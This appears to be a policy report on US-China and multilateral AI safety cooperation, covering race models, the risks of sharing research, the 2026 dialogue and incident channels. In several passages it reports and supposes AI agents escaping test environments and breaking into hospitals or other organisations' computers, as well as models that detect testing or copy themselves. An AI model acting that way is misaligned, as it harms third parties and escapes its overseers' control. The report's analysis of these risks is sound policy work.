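The research could eventually improve public assurance. One of the Canadian grants went to Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, who is studying failures too rare for ordinary tests to reveal. A tester who sees no failures in 10,000 independent attempts can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 10,000. If people made ten million similar requests a day, that would allow for up to 3,000 failures. With better methods for estimating such rates, a minister could tell the public roughly how often a safeguard is likely to fail, and other scientists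 could check the figure.

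## The argument that sharing safety research with a rival backfires

Countries that jointly fund safety research assume that each of them gains when another's AI becomes safer. This assumption is easier to accept for Britain and Canada than for the United States and China, which each want their AI to stay ahead of the other's. A method that makes a rival's AI safer may also make it more powerful. Critics therefore argue that sharing technical safety research could leave both the United States and China in more danger than if each had worked alone.

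### Four risks in four areas of research

Bucknall and colleagues describe four ways in which such cooperation could go wrong:

- It could advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than the country that shares, so that a leader loses some of its lead.
- It could expose secrets. Two countries that studied how AI might attack computer networks might have to explain how their own networks work.
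- It could give a hostile partner an opening for sabotage, such as planting a hidden weakness (a "backdoor") in software that both sides use.

They considered these risks in four areas of research: verification, protocols (agreed procedures), infrastructure (the computers and software that researchers use) and evaluations. The table summarises their assessment and gives one example for each area.

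| Area and example | More dangerous AI everywhere | A bigger gain for the rival | Exposed secrets | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking how much computing a training run used | Unlikely, unless the checks reveal unknown properties of a model | Unlikely if inspectors confirm only what both sides already know | A real concern, since inspectors could learn about chips and security systems | A backdoor could let a country fake compliance |
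| Protocols: agreeing what counts as an AI incident | Unlikely, since the text records existing knowledge | Minimal | Avoidable by leaving out sensitive subjects | Little direct opening, though states may bend standards to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure: building a shared computing cluster | Possible, since the same tools can help build stronger models | Possible, but partners can more easily see each other's progress on a shared system | Possible if the cluster builds on national systems | A serious concern, since partners could misuse the chips or plant backdoors |
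| Evaluations: testing whether a model can hack | Mostly indirect, if developers start aiming for high scores | Possible, since ways of bringing out a model's best performance also make it more useful | Serious for hacking, slight for bias | Slight for shared test questions, greater if testers get access to models |

Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. A verification method usually confirms something the developer already knows, so it need not show anyone how to build a better model. A protocol mostly records what both sides know, and neither side needs access to the other's systems to write it. Infrastructure and evaluations more often give a partner something it can use directly. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" improves its answers outside a test as well as in it.

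Even the easier areas need precautions. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing a verification tool's code and paying outsiders who find flaws, to make a backdoor harder to hide. Countries could also limit what inspectors see. The Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed surveillance planes over one another, allowed only certified sensors with an agreed resolution. Similarly, data centre inspectors might count the chips without recording how the guards and alarms work.

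Countries can use protocols to pursue national interests. World Trade Organization rules tell countries to prefer international standards to domestic ones. Bucknall and colleagues say that Chinese organisations have pushed standards through the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and then used these rules to justify imposing those standards on foreign companies in China. They regard such misuse as the exception, though.

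The paper's ranking leaves out the benefits of cooperation, so a government cannot use it to decide where to cooperate. A definition of an AI incident is safe to share partly because it reveals little. Joint testing is riskier, but it exposed the faulty arithmetic score in Singapore. Some of the paper's contributors also have a stake in cooperation. Two work for the Safe AI Forum, which hosts dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists. That doesn't make their analysis wrong, but a similar analysis by security officials would be a useful check on it.

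### How a safety method made AI more useful

The usual example of capability spillover, in which safety research makes AI more capable, is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one. Engineers train a second model, called a reward model, on these choices to predict which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the original model to give answers that the reward model scores higher.

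The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is:

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If A's score is 2 points higher than B's, the predicted chance is about 88%.

Engineers can use the method to discourage a model from explaining how to make poisons. But people also prefer clear answers that follow their instructions, so the same training makes the model more helpful. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Models trained with the method were also more truthful and, when told to be respectful, less likely to write toxic text. OpenAI used a similar method for ChatGPT, which it released later that year.

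An American laboratory that shared reinforcement learning from human feedback with a Chinese one purely for safety reasons would also have helped it build a better product. But researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had already published an early version of the method in 2017, so banning official cooperation would have kept little from China unless researchers had also stopped publishing. The risk of a new proposal therefore depends on what the rival would learn from cooperation that it could not learn from published work.

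The size of the spillover is hard to predict. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models how to divide computing power between safety and other uses. It treats the size of the spillover as uncertain, along with how productive safety research is and how well its results carry over to stronger models.

Government agreements are also less necessary for methods with a large spillover, because companies will want to adopt a safety method that makes AI more useful anyway. Governments could do more good by sharing methods that cost money or slow a system down, such as tools for stopping a misbehaving agent. These methods are also less likely to strengthen a rival.

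### Why a small lead could be dangerous

Even research with no spillover might affect how carefully rivals behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so more caution slows it down, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is its chance of avoiding a disaster.

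A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Each of the other teams then gets 1 − e from a rival's success, where e is its enmity towards the winner. When enmity is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, a leader with a lead of d over the next team chooses:

s = d ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

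With a lead of 0.2 and full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, safety rises to 0.4 and the chance of disaster falls to 60%.

The formula comes from the choice facing the second-place team. Suppose that enmity is 0.5 and the leader's safety is 0.4. The second team starts 0.2 behind, so it must cut its own safety to just below 0.2 to overtake. Winning that way is worth about 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, also 0.2, so it gains nothing by overtaking. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the second team could win with safety of almost 0.4. That would be better than the 0.3 it would get from losing, so it would overtake.

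The worry about helping a rival catch up has some support. If joint research cut the leader's lead by 10%, it would have to reduce enmity by more than 10% to make the leader more careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing discoveries and merging projects could reduce enmity, but nobody can measure the enmity between Washington and Beijing on a scale from 0 to 1 to check whether it would fall enough.

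The result depends on assuming that there is one race with one winner, that only the winner can cause a disaster, and that caution always slows a team down. The danger shrinks if skipping precautions gains a team little, and a shared safety method could have that effect. Armstrong and colleagues did not model this. By the same reasoning, though, if both sides adopted a method that halved the speed lost to safety, the leader with a lead of 0.2 and full enmity could choose a safety level of 0.4 instead of 0.2.

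Experiments on this are at an early stage. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links falling behind in a simulated race to less safe choices. But the race was short and artificial, and an unsafe choice endangered only the competitor who made it. The researchers also did not plan the analysis behind this finding in advance, so another team should try to replicate the result.

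### Knowing what a rival can do

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information could make the race more dangerous. The table applies their formulas to two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1.5.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with full enmity | Chance of disaster with enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 25% | 0% |
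| Only its own capability | 50% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 52% | 30% |

A team that knows only its own capability will cut corners if it is weak, but a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When both capabilities are public, even a strong leader cuts corners if it sees a rival close behind. Public knowledge can also reduce corner-cutting, because a leader who sees that its rival is far behind can take more care. In this example, publishing the rival's capability changes the risk by only two or three percentage points, while halving enmity lowers it by much more.

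Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, made the race less predictable by letting luck play a part. A state's performance, k, is its capability minus its safety, and its chance of beating a rival is:

e^(m × k₁) ÷ (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here e is again the mathematical constant, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. A state whose performance is 0.2 higher than its rival's has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, and a 98% chance if m is 20.

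In one model of an AI race, making capabilities public is more dangerous than keeping them private only when small leads are highly decisive. In one example from the model, the switch comes when m, which measures how decisive a lead is, is about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.2 gives a 77% chance of winning. If luck matters more than that, public information makes the race safer.

A Cold War example shows how not knowing a rival's strength can be dangerous. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the United States was far behind, and the country built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Emery-Xu and colleagues think credible information might have prevented this race. They chose cases that fitted their model, so the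 example illustrates the model but doesn't test it.

Sharing a safety method doesn't necessarily reveal a capability. A paper on how to detect when a model is lying may help a rival without showing how good the writers' best model is. But some safety cooperation does reveal capabilities, such as a joint test of an unreleased model. Governments could share the test and keep the scores secret, but partners often need to compare scores to find mistakes. They could first compare scores on a model that anyone can download, as the Network did in its pilot, and then each test their own secret models alone.

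Rivals may also want to know whether the other side has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that keep improving a technology while the risk of disaster stays the same or grows. Each company can stop for good, and in the dangerous part of the race each would prefer to stop if the other did. If each can see immediately when the other stops, both stop by a predictable point. If detection is too slow, both may race until disaster strikes. If it is fast enough, the expected delay in stopping is at most roughly proportional to the time detection takes.

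Faster detection can delay stopping when the companies trust each other only moderately. Each may decide to wait for proof that the other has stopped, whereas with slower detection both might have stopped immediately. Detection has to become even faster before stopping early is again in both companies' interests.

Fudenberg and Koh say their model may also apply to the United States and China. If it does, it strengthens the case for joint research on how each side could verify whether the other had stopped a training run. But in the model, stopping is permanent. A government can restart a project, so inspectors would have to keep checking.

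### When safer AI leads to more risk-taking

A safety breakthrough might lead countries to use AI they would otherwise consider too dangerous. Economists call this risk compensation. An example would be drivers going faster because they wear seatbelts.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before learning how to control its risks. If rivals are avoiding the riskiest versions, making those versions safer may do less good than expected, or even increase the overall danger.

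A made-up example shows how. Suppose a country can deploy either of two AI systems:

- The cautious system has a 2% chance of causing a disaster. If it doesn't, the country has a 40% chance of winning the race.
- The powerful system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If it doesn't, the country has a 60% chance of winning.

Winning is worth 1 to the country, losing is worth 0.5 and a disaster is worth 0. If we ignore disasters that the rival might cause, the cautious system is worth 0.98 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or 0.686. The powerful one is worth 0.8 × (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), or 0.64, so the country deploys the cautious system.

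Suppose a rival shares research that cuts the powerful system's risk of disaster from 20% to 10%. The system's value rises to 0.72 and the country switches to it, which raises the country's chance of disaster from 2% to 10%. If the research had cut the powerful system's risk to 1%, the country would still have switched, but its chance of disaster would have fallen from 2% to 1%.

The research also helps if the rivals are bitter enemies. If losing is worth nothing to a country, then without the research the cautious system is worth 0.392 and the powerful one 0.48, so the country would deploy the powerful system anyway. Sharing the research then cuts the chance of disaster from 20% to 10%. Hostility makes the race more dangerous, but it can also make safety research more useful, because a country already taking the biggest available risk cannot respond to the research by taking a bigger one.

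Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a related model that Trager and several colleagues developed. In that model, companies can respond to a safety breakthrough by making their AI more powerful, so that it ends up about as risky as before. A breakthrough always reduces risk if companies have already made their AI as powerful as they practically can. In the model, a breakthrough can also increase risk overall, but Modeling Cooperation calls this "highly unlikely to apply in practice" because it requires restrictive assumptions.

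AI companies probably fall somewhere in between. OpenAI strengthened its protections before releasing GPT-6 Astra, so it was not ignoring safety, but it might still use better safeguards to justify releasing a more dangerous model sooner. If governments set an enforceable limit on risk, a company could not offset all of a safety improvement by taking more risk.

### The case against sharing with China

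Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri introduced a bill in January 2025 to ban Americans from developing AI with Chinese organisations. He argued that American money and data put into Chinese AI would eventually be used against the United States. An opponent of cooperation could add that cutting ties works, since the China Initiative harmed the research of Chinese scientists who had relied on American partners.

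The best reply is that safety research differs from most other technology. Americans may be safer if Chinese engineers build a worse fighter jet, but an AI agent that those engineers can't control could attack computers in America. A broad ban on joint work would make that more likely while doing little to stop Chinese companies from reading published American research. This reply is weaker for secret methods and for safety research that would also make AI much more capable.

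Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a country with far more advanced AI would gain a decisive military advantage, and that a two-year lead would leave much more time for safety work than a two-month lead. The formula in *Racing to the Precipice* supports his argument about lead time up to a point, since doubling the lead doubles the leader's safety.

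But halving enmity has the same effect in that formula, and measures to protect a lead may increase enmity. A lead of two years may also be unrealistic, since AISI found that some open models, which anyone in China can download, were only months behind closed ones on cyber tasks. A lead makes people safer only if the leader uses the time to work on safety. Aschenbrenner's argument is a good reason to keep the designs of powerful models secret, but a weaker reason to keep safeguards secret.

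Others doubt that anyone could enforce an agreement. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who both said in January 2026 they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei added that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". This is a serious objection to a joint pause, but it matters less for sharing safeguards, because a country that uses a good safeguard protects itself as well as others and so needs less policing.

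### The case for sharing

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, argued for sharing at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025. He said countries would not work together where their interests conflict, such as on cyberattacks, but that no government wants AI to take control from people, so any country that learned how to prevent this would want to tell the others. Hinton thought the methods for making AI well-intentioned might be largely separate from those for making it intelligent. If so, countries could share the first kind and keep the second secret.

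Training on human feedback is the strongest counterexample to Hinton's view, because it made models both better behaved and more useful. Researchers would have to check whether each safety method also makes models more capable before sharing it. They could train two copies of a model, one with the method and one without, and compare how well they do on tasks unrelated to safety. A small difference would support Hinton's view for that method, though the effect might still be larger in a more advanced model.

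Yoshua Bengio, a contributor to the paper by Bucknall and colleagues, also supports cooperation with conditions. According to the paper, countries could share, for example, a technique that reliably makes an AI system less likely to copy and improve itself without human approval, if sharing it reduced the overall risk and revealed no sensitive information. A sceptic could reply that governments may not know how sharing a technique affects the overall risk until after they have shared it, and they can't take it back. Governments could reduce this danger by starting with techniques that researchers have already published, and by working together to test and improve them.

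Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that sharing technology could also be part of a bargain. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to build them in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology. A leading AI country might offer useful technology to countries far behind in return for a promise not to join the race. Such a deal would be hard to reach with China, which has more reason than most countries to think it could win.

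In a more realistic bargain, the two would exchange safety work of similar value. For example, each could supply a method for testing safeguards and report the results of trying the other's method on an open model. Either side could stop if the other contributed nothing useful, and neither would need to give the other access to its best models. They could then decide whether to try something riskier, such as inspecting a data centre.

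## The American and Chinese government dialogue on AI

The American and Chinese governments have talked about AI risks on and off since 2024, but they have never announced a joint test or an exchange of safety methods. By late November 2026 they had agreed to hold a continuing dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. The Americans also said the two presidents had agreed to keep people involved in military decisions.

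### From Geneva to Washington

American and Chinese officials held their first meeting specifically about AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement. The White House reported that its delegation had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry reported that its delegation had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI and said that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing AI. No second round took place while Joe Biden was president.

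On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting, so anyone could see that they had agreed to the same thing. The agreement included no way to check compliance. Little cooperation followed in the next year and a half, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

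The talks revived when Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, though the governments described the result differently. Guo Jiakun, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, said the presidents had agreed to launch "an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence". Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said they would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors". Guo's description could include almost any subject. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University thought the talks might cover youth employment, which has little to do with the aim Bessent emphasised. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reported that the governments had still announced few details two months after the visit.

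The first AI talks under the new arrangement took place during trade negotiations in the United States in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, led the talks. Bessent called the meeting on trade and AI "very successful" (CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026)). According to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話* (2026), he also announced a hotline between the two countries and another meeting of senior officials in Shenzhen in November, and he named runaway AI agents as one of the risks.

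Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue and the incident channel at their Washington summit later that week. Their governments' accounts mostly matched, but the Chinese foreign ministry called the talks the "China-US AI Dialogue", while the White House called them the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

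The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so the American and Chinese names probably cover the same systems. But without a shared definition, an official could take the American name literally and argue that an ordinary AI agent's mistakes did not need reporting because the agent was not superintelligent.

The governments also counted the meetings differently, though neither included the Geneva talks. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue had taken place in September. The American administration described the November talks as the first, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

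On 28 September a reporter asked Guo whether China had accepted the American approach, since the new arrangement focused on safety and warnings rather than the broader rules China usually wanted. According to Sputnik's Chinese service, Guo repeated China's support for a central UN role and called the talks with Washington an "important pathway" for global governance, but did not say whether China's position had changed. China could therefore present a narrow deal with the United States as part of its wider diplomacy, even if Washington described it as a limited safety measure.

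### Whether the November round took place

It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported on 21 November that the two sides had confirmed that it would be held on 27 November. But neither government appears to have announced that it happened or published any result by the start of December.

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and some people had expected the dialogue to take place around their meeting. China's account of the meeting promised greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. However, this discussion probably should not be counted as the planned round. A caption in Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published five days later, still described the next dialogue as due in November.

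China's commerce ministry did publicise other meetings held under the same trade arrangements. On 19 November it mentioned a video meeting of the new trade council and said an agriculture group would meet soon (Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels*). That group met on 23 and 24 November, and the ministry announced it the next day (Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*). The ministry appears to have said nothing about AI, which is a reason to doubt that the round took place on time, but officials might have met privately or delayed an announcement.

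Putting the AI talks under the trade negotiations helps because the negotiators meet often, and Bessent and He can take a proposal directly to their presidents. But it also makes the AI talks vulnerable to disputes over tariffs and minerals. The current trade truce must be extended by 10 January 2027, and if the negotiations collapse, the AI talks could too.

### The spoken agreement on military AI

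The day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes two versions of the promise from the interview, one that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and another that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

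These are very different commitments. Suppose a general orders an attack and lets a fleet of drones choose 300 targets without further human approval. He has kept the second promise, because a human launched the operation, but he has broken the first up to 300 times. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that the American administration has not explained whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike.

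The Chinese foreign ministry gave a more general account, saying that the two countries should prevent AI security risks and keep the technology under human control, but it did not mention limits on military systems. According to VOA, the American government's broadcaster, no written statement from the talks includes the agreement Bessent described. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would monitor compliance.

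This makes the 2026 agreement broader than the 2024 one on nuclear weapons, but less well documented. Both governments published the 2024 promise, whereas the public evidence for the 2026 agreement is one American official's recollection and a sentence from the Chinese side that is consistent with it.

China was willing to mention military AI in a diplomatic statement the same month. On 25 November, the Chinese and Dutch foreign ministers issued a statement that supported more international governance of it, according to United Daily News. This doesn't show that Xi would have signed Bessent's version, because supporting governance in general commits China to less than a limit on its own forces would.

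Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. He worries that without clear limits, commanders under pressure will accept what a machine recommends. Officers would still approve the decisions, but their approval might mean very little. A useful rule would have to cover whether an officer is present and how much time and information that officer gets.

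The two militaries already hold meetings where they could work out such details. Their crisis communication group met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai*, but the public accounts of that meeting do not mention AI.

### What an incident channel needs

An incident channel needs rules as well as a telephone line. In September, Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out some of the missing rules in *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: which incidents a government should report, how quickly, with what information, and what would happen if it failed to. It also said the two countries should first agree on what counts as a serious risk.

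A government has to learn of an AI incident before it can warn anyone about it. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both countries would first need to require big AI companies to report serious incidents. A California law passed in 2025 already requires large AI developers to report certain incidents to the state, usually within 15 days, and Chinese cybersecurity rules require network operators to report serious incidents within hours. Neither set of rules was designed to provide information for an international warning line, and an incident could fall outside both.

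The governments also need a threshold for sending a warning, and they have not published one. Triolo thinks a likely threshold is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Triolo's threshold would produce earlier warnings, but so many more that officials might stop taking them seriously.

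Each government needs someone on duty who can understand a technical report and reach a senior official at night. The governments also need rules for protecting secrets, because a company will be reluctant to report an incident if it expects its rivals to learn how its model works. They must also agree on what each side does after a warning. None of these arrangements is public either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the governments' statements about who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. They may have settled some of this privately, but on 10 November Bessent was still saying that they were establishing the channel.

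A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a precedent for the last rule. Each country promised to notify the other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might lead to a nuclear explosion. Each also promised to try to make the weapon harmless if it owned it. An AI version could require the country where an agent was running to stop it.

### How a warning might work

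Suppose an American company is testing an agent in California at 6 p.m. on a Friday in winter, which is 10 a.m. on Saturday in China. The agent escapes its test environment and gets into the computers of a hospital in Chengdu, and the hospital has to turn ambulances away. Three hours later, the company notices strange network traffic and stops the agent, but it doesn't yet know whose computers the agent reached.

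After an incident, an AI company first has to decide whether to tell its own government. If it takes the 15 days that California usually allows, the channel between the American and Chinese governments will be useless. A rule requiring a first report within an hour would help, even if the company could say only that an agent had got into an unknown foreign network.

An American official then has to decide whether to warn China. Under Triolo's threshold, the unauthorised access is enough to justify a warning, so the official can send one that evening. Under Chan's, the official may have to wait until someone discovers that the network belongs to a hospital. The Chinese government will probably discover this first, so it would be sensible to also let the country that suffers the damage start the conversation.

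By now it is Saturday afternoon in Beijing. If the Chinese end has a trained duty officer, the American can tell that person when the agent started, which internet addresses it used and when the company stopped it. The hospital can use this information to find what the agent changed. It will also want to know which software flaw let the agent in. But American hospitals may use the same software, and describing the flaw could show Chinese hackers how to attack those hospitals. One solution is to report the flaw to the software's maker, which can send a fix to every customer, though the hospital might have to wait days for it.

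The Chinese government must then decide whether to believe the warning. Christopher LaRoche argues in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that such an incident was not a deliberate attack. A country that had attacked the hospital on purpose could send the same message claiming an accident. The Americans could make their account more credible by sharing the part of the agent's log that shows how it reached the hospital. China could agree to confirm receipt of the warning, preserve its own records, and hold off any retaliation while its experts compared those records with the American log.

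If the agent reached a nuclear command system instead, the call should go quickly to the two presidents, according to Melanie Sisson of Brookings. They would have less time to compare logs, so officials would need to agree on the procedure beforehand.

The case would be harder if a criminal in a third country were running the agent on a Chinese model that anyone can download. Bessent has described the channel as a way for each government to report incidents involving its own models. But the Chinese government might not know about this incident, and the developer could not switch the model off. The governments would have to decide whether responsibility for giving the warning depends on who made the model, where it is running or who first notices the damage.

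Even a well-designed channel might fail when relations are bad. The two militaries' regular talks on safety at sea stopped in August 2022, after the American politician Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan, and did not resume until April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree 2027 maritime working group agenda*. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo thinks an AI channel could stay useful in tense periods if it protects sensitive information well enough. Letting technical staff send warnings without first getting political permission would also help, since politicians are the most likely to stop talking during a dispute.

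### Exchanging ways to test models

Most of the dialogue concerns diplomacy and emergencies, but one American aim bears directly on safety research. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that Bessent, in his speech of 10 November, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for "evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention this, but some Chinese-language media reported the idea, including Phoenix TV in *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Abiri argued in Caixin that the countries should next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

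An official exchange could be useful because China is not a member of the Network. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, suggested discussing how to test models that recognise when they are being tested, and how to build secure test environments. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he thought such exchanges could improve safety without binding either country to limits.

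The two sides would have to share more than each can already read, and unpublished failures would be the most useful addition. For example, an American tester might describe three failed methods of isolating an agent and save a Chinese team from trying them. The testers would also have to meet, because a treasury secretary and a vice premier are unlikely to compare code as the teams in the Network's pilot did.

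Chan recommends starting with "selective sharing", including discussion of incidents that are already public. This is a realistic first step, though it would probably help diplomats understand each other more than it would help researchers. James Andrew Lewis, who has taken part in negotiations with China, thinks standards and guidelines are more realistic than arms control, partly because the countries lack the data an arms control negotiation would need.

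The dialogue has probably not sped up safety research so far. Neither government has reported exchanging methods, comparing results or assigning researchers to a shared problem. Even if the November round took place as planned, a first discussion of testing would take months to affect anyone's work.

### Talking while tightening chip controls

The strongest American argument for the talks is that they show the United States where Chinese AI is going and what is succeeding or failing. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, made this argument to an audience in July. Such information could be valuable even if the talks produced no research or agreements. But Chu also said that staying out of the talks would make it harder to understand China's vulnerabilities and "how to exploit" them. A Chinese official who read this would have good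 reason to say less about failures, which are what safety researchers most need to hear about.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest September agreement may be close to the most the relationship allows. He says the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give much away. He still thinks the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Chan says Trump is more willing to approve discussions because he believes America is ahead. That willingness might not last. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated in October that the best Chinese models were about 3% behind American ones on benchmark scores, down from 15% earlier in the year.

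The United States was also trying to protect its lead. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese organisations rent in overseas data centres. China's commerce ministry objected on the day the presidents met. On 1 December it complained again about the limits on remote computing, and about American sanctions on Chinese AI start-ups accused of stealing trade secrets, according to United Daily News. The Treasury, which leads the AI dialogue for the United States, had imposed those sanctions.

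Bessent says competition has nothing to do with the military agreement. He is right that rivals can agree on safety measures while they compete, as the United States and the Soviet Union did. But safety and competition are harder to keep separate when the same officials handle both. Sun suggested in May that holding separate meetings for disputes over chips would improve the atmosphere. The controls have not ended the dialogue, since the presidents still met and promised more cooperation on AI. But they make both governments less likely to share technical information generously, because each has just been reminded that the other might use what it learns to compete.

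### How far to believe each government

The public can be most confident about the points on which the two governments' accounts match. Each has reasons to describe the talks differently, so when both write that they agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel, they almost certainly did. But their agreement does not show that a warning would arrive, or that either country has made its AI safer.

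American statements about the dialogue are more specific than Chinese ones. Bessent mentioned testing before release and human involvement in military operations, but the Chinese accounts confirm neither in those terms. Trump's comments make it harder to tell how much the administration wants from the talks. In September he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because the United States might lose its lead, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the Shenzhen summit he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" but also said "we have to be careful" with the technology.

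The Chinese government has said in writing that AI should stay under human control, and no American official has contradicted it. But this principle is so general that it would be hard to show that China had broken it. China has also consistently supported the UN, though the public learns nothing from this about how Chinese companies test their models.

Both governments could make the incident channel more credible without revealing secrets. The hotline between Washington and Moscow, set up in 1963, carries test messages every hour, so its operators know that it works. American and Chinese officials could likewise test the AI channel with an invented incident, publish how long each side took to answer, and announce who runs each end.

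The military agreement would be even easier to improve. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, and each government could include the same sentence about human involvement in its account of the meeting. If China declined, the public would learn that Bessent had gone further in his version than China was willing to go.

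## Public trust and the cross-border incidents of 2026

Most people say they want international rules for AI, but there is much less survey evidence on whether they would believe an international body that told them a system was safe. It is also unclear whether cooperation gets warnings to the public sooner when something goes wrong. The incidents of 2026, in which agents run by OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers in the United States and Australia, provide some evidence on this second question.

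### Support for international rules

In the University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025), 76% of respondents agreed that international law should regulate AI. The study surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025, according to Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025). Fewer respondents supported regulation by their own government (69%) or by a dedicated independent regulator (64%). Respondents could agree with every option, so the figures are clearer evidence that people want regulation than of which kind they want most.

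The preference for international rules is much weaker when people have to choose between proposals. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, gave 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and asked them to choose between the two. The proposals varied in whether they put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and set rules nationally or internationally. Putting safety first raised a proposal's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points, while making it international raised the chance by only about 3.

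Respondents overall slightly preferred international AI rules to national ones. People in Brazil, Britain, Germany, India and South Africa favoured international rules, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was strongest for military AI.

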